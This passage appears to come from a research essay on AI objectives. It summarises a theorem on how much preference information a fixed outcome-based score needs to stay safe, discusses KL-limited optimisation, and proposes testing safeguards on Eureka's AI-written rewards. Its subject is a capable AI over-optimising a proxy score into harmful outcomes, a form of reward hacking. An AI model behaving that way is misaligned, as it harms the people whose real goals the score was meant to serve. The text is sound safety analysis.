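Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when limits of this kind become necessary. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes. An agent acting at random would be fairly harmless, since it would hardly manage to achieve anything. A very capable agent with an arbitrary score would rearrange the world to suit that score. They prove that, to do better than a chosen safety threshold, the score must contain at least

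(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and the value of optimising an arbitrary score. The factor 1/p arises because the first safe outcome on a list may be impossible to reach, so the score has to rank many others correctly as well.

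Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary score leads to a value of about 0.01, and p is one in a million. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. If p is one in a billion, it requires 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues have much larger amounts in mind, up to billions of terabytes for a coding agent. Amounts that large would require safe outcomes to be extraordinarily rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

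The request to make the help desk better is 25 characters long, or 200 bits as plain text, which is far too little by any of these estimates. But the theorem assumes an AI that starts with no idea which outcomes people prefer. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about those preferences, and this general knowledge could supply much of the missing information. The theorem also gives no definite result for a help-desk agent with today's abilities, which is far from knowing its environment thoroughly.

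If the conditions hold, limiting the agent can turn a harmful search into a useful one. Under the paper's "Goldilocks' Law", for any amount of information, however small, there is some score and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline. The limit in the proof is a KL penalty like the one used for language models. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right level, which depends on the true goal. There are also alternatives to limiting capability, because the result covers fixed scores that depend only on outcomes. An agent could keep learning what people want as it works, or train to imitate good actions.

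### Tests on AI-written objectives

The tests of quantilizers and side-effect penalties used scores written by people, as did most of those in *Correlated Proxies*. The tests of early stopping by angle used randomly generated rewards, and those of caution and reward-model ensembles used learned rewards. The two tests on majority votes and judge panels come closest to testing AI-supplied scores, but people wrote the rule that turned the models' opinions into a reward, so neither tested a formula written by an AI.

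Eureka's robot tasks would make a direct test of these methods fairly easy, because they already have both AI-written rewards and a human-written measure of success. Researchers could train on the same rewards with and without a drift penalty, early stopping or a worst-case rule, and use the human measure only to score the final results. They would have to include the rewards that Eureka discarded, because it kept only those that did well on the human measure.
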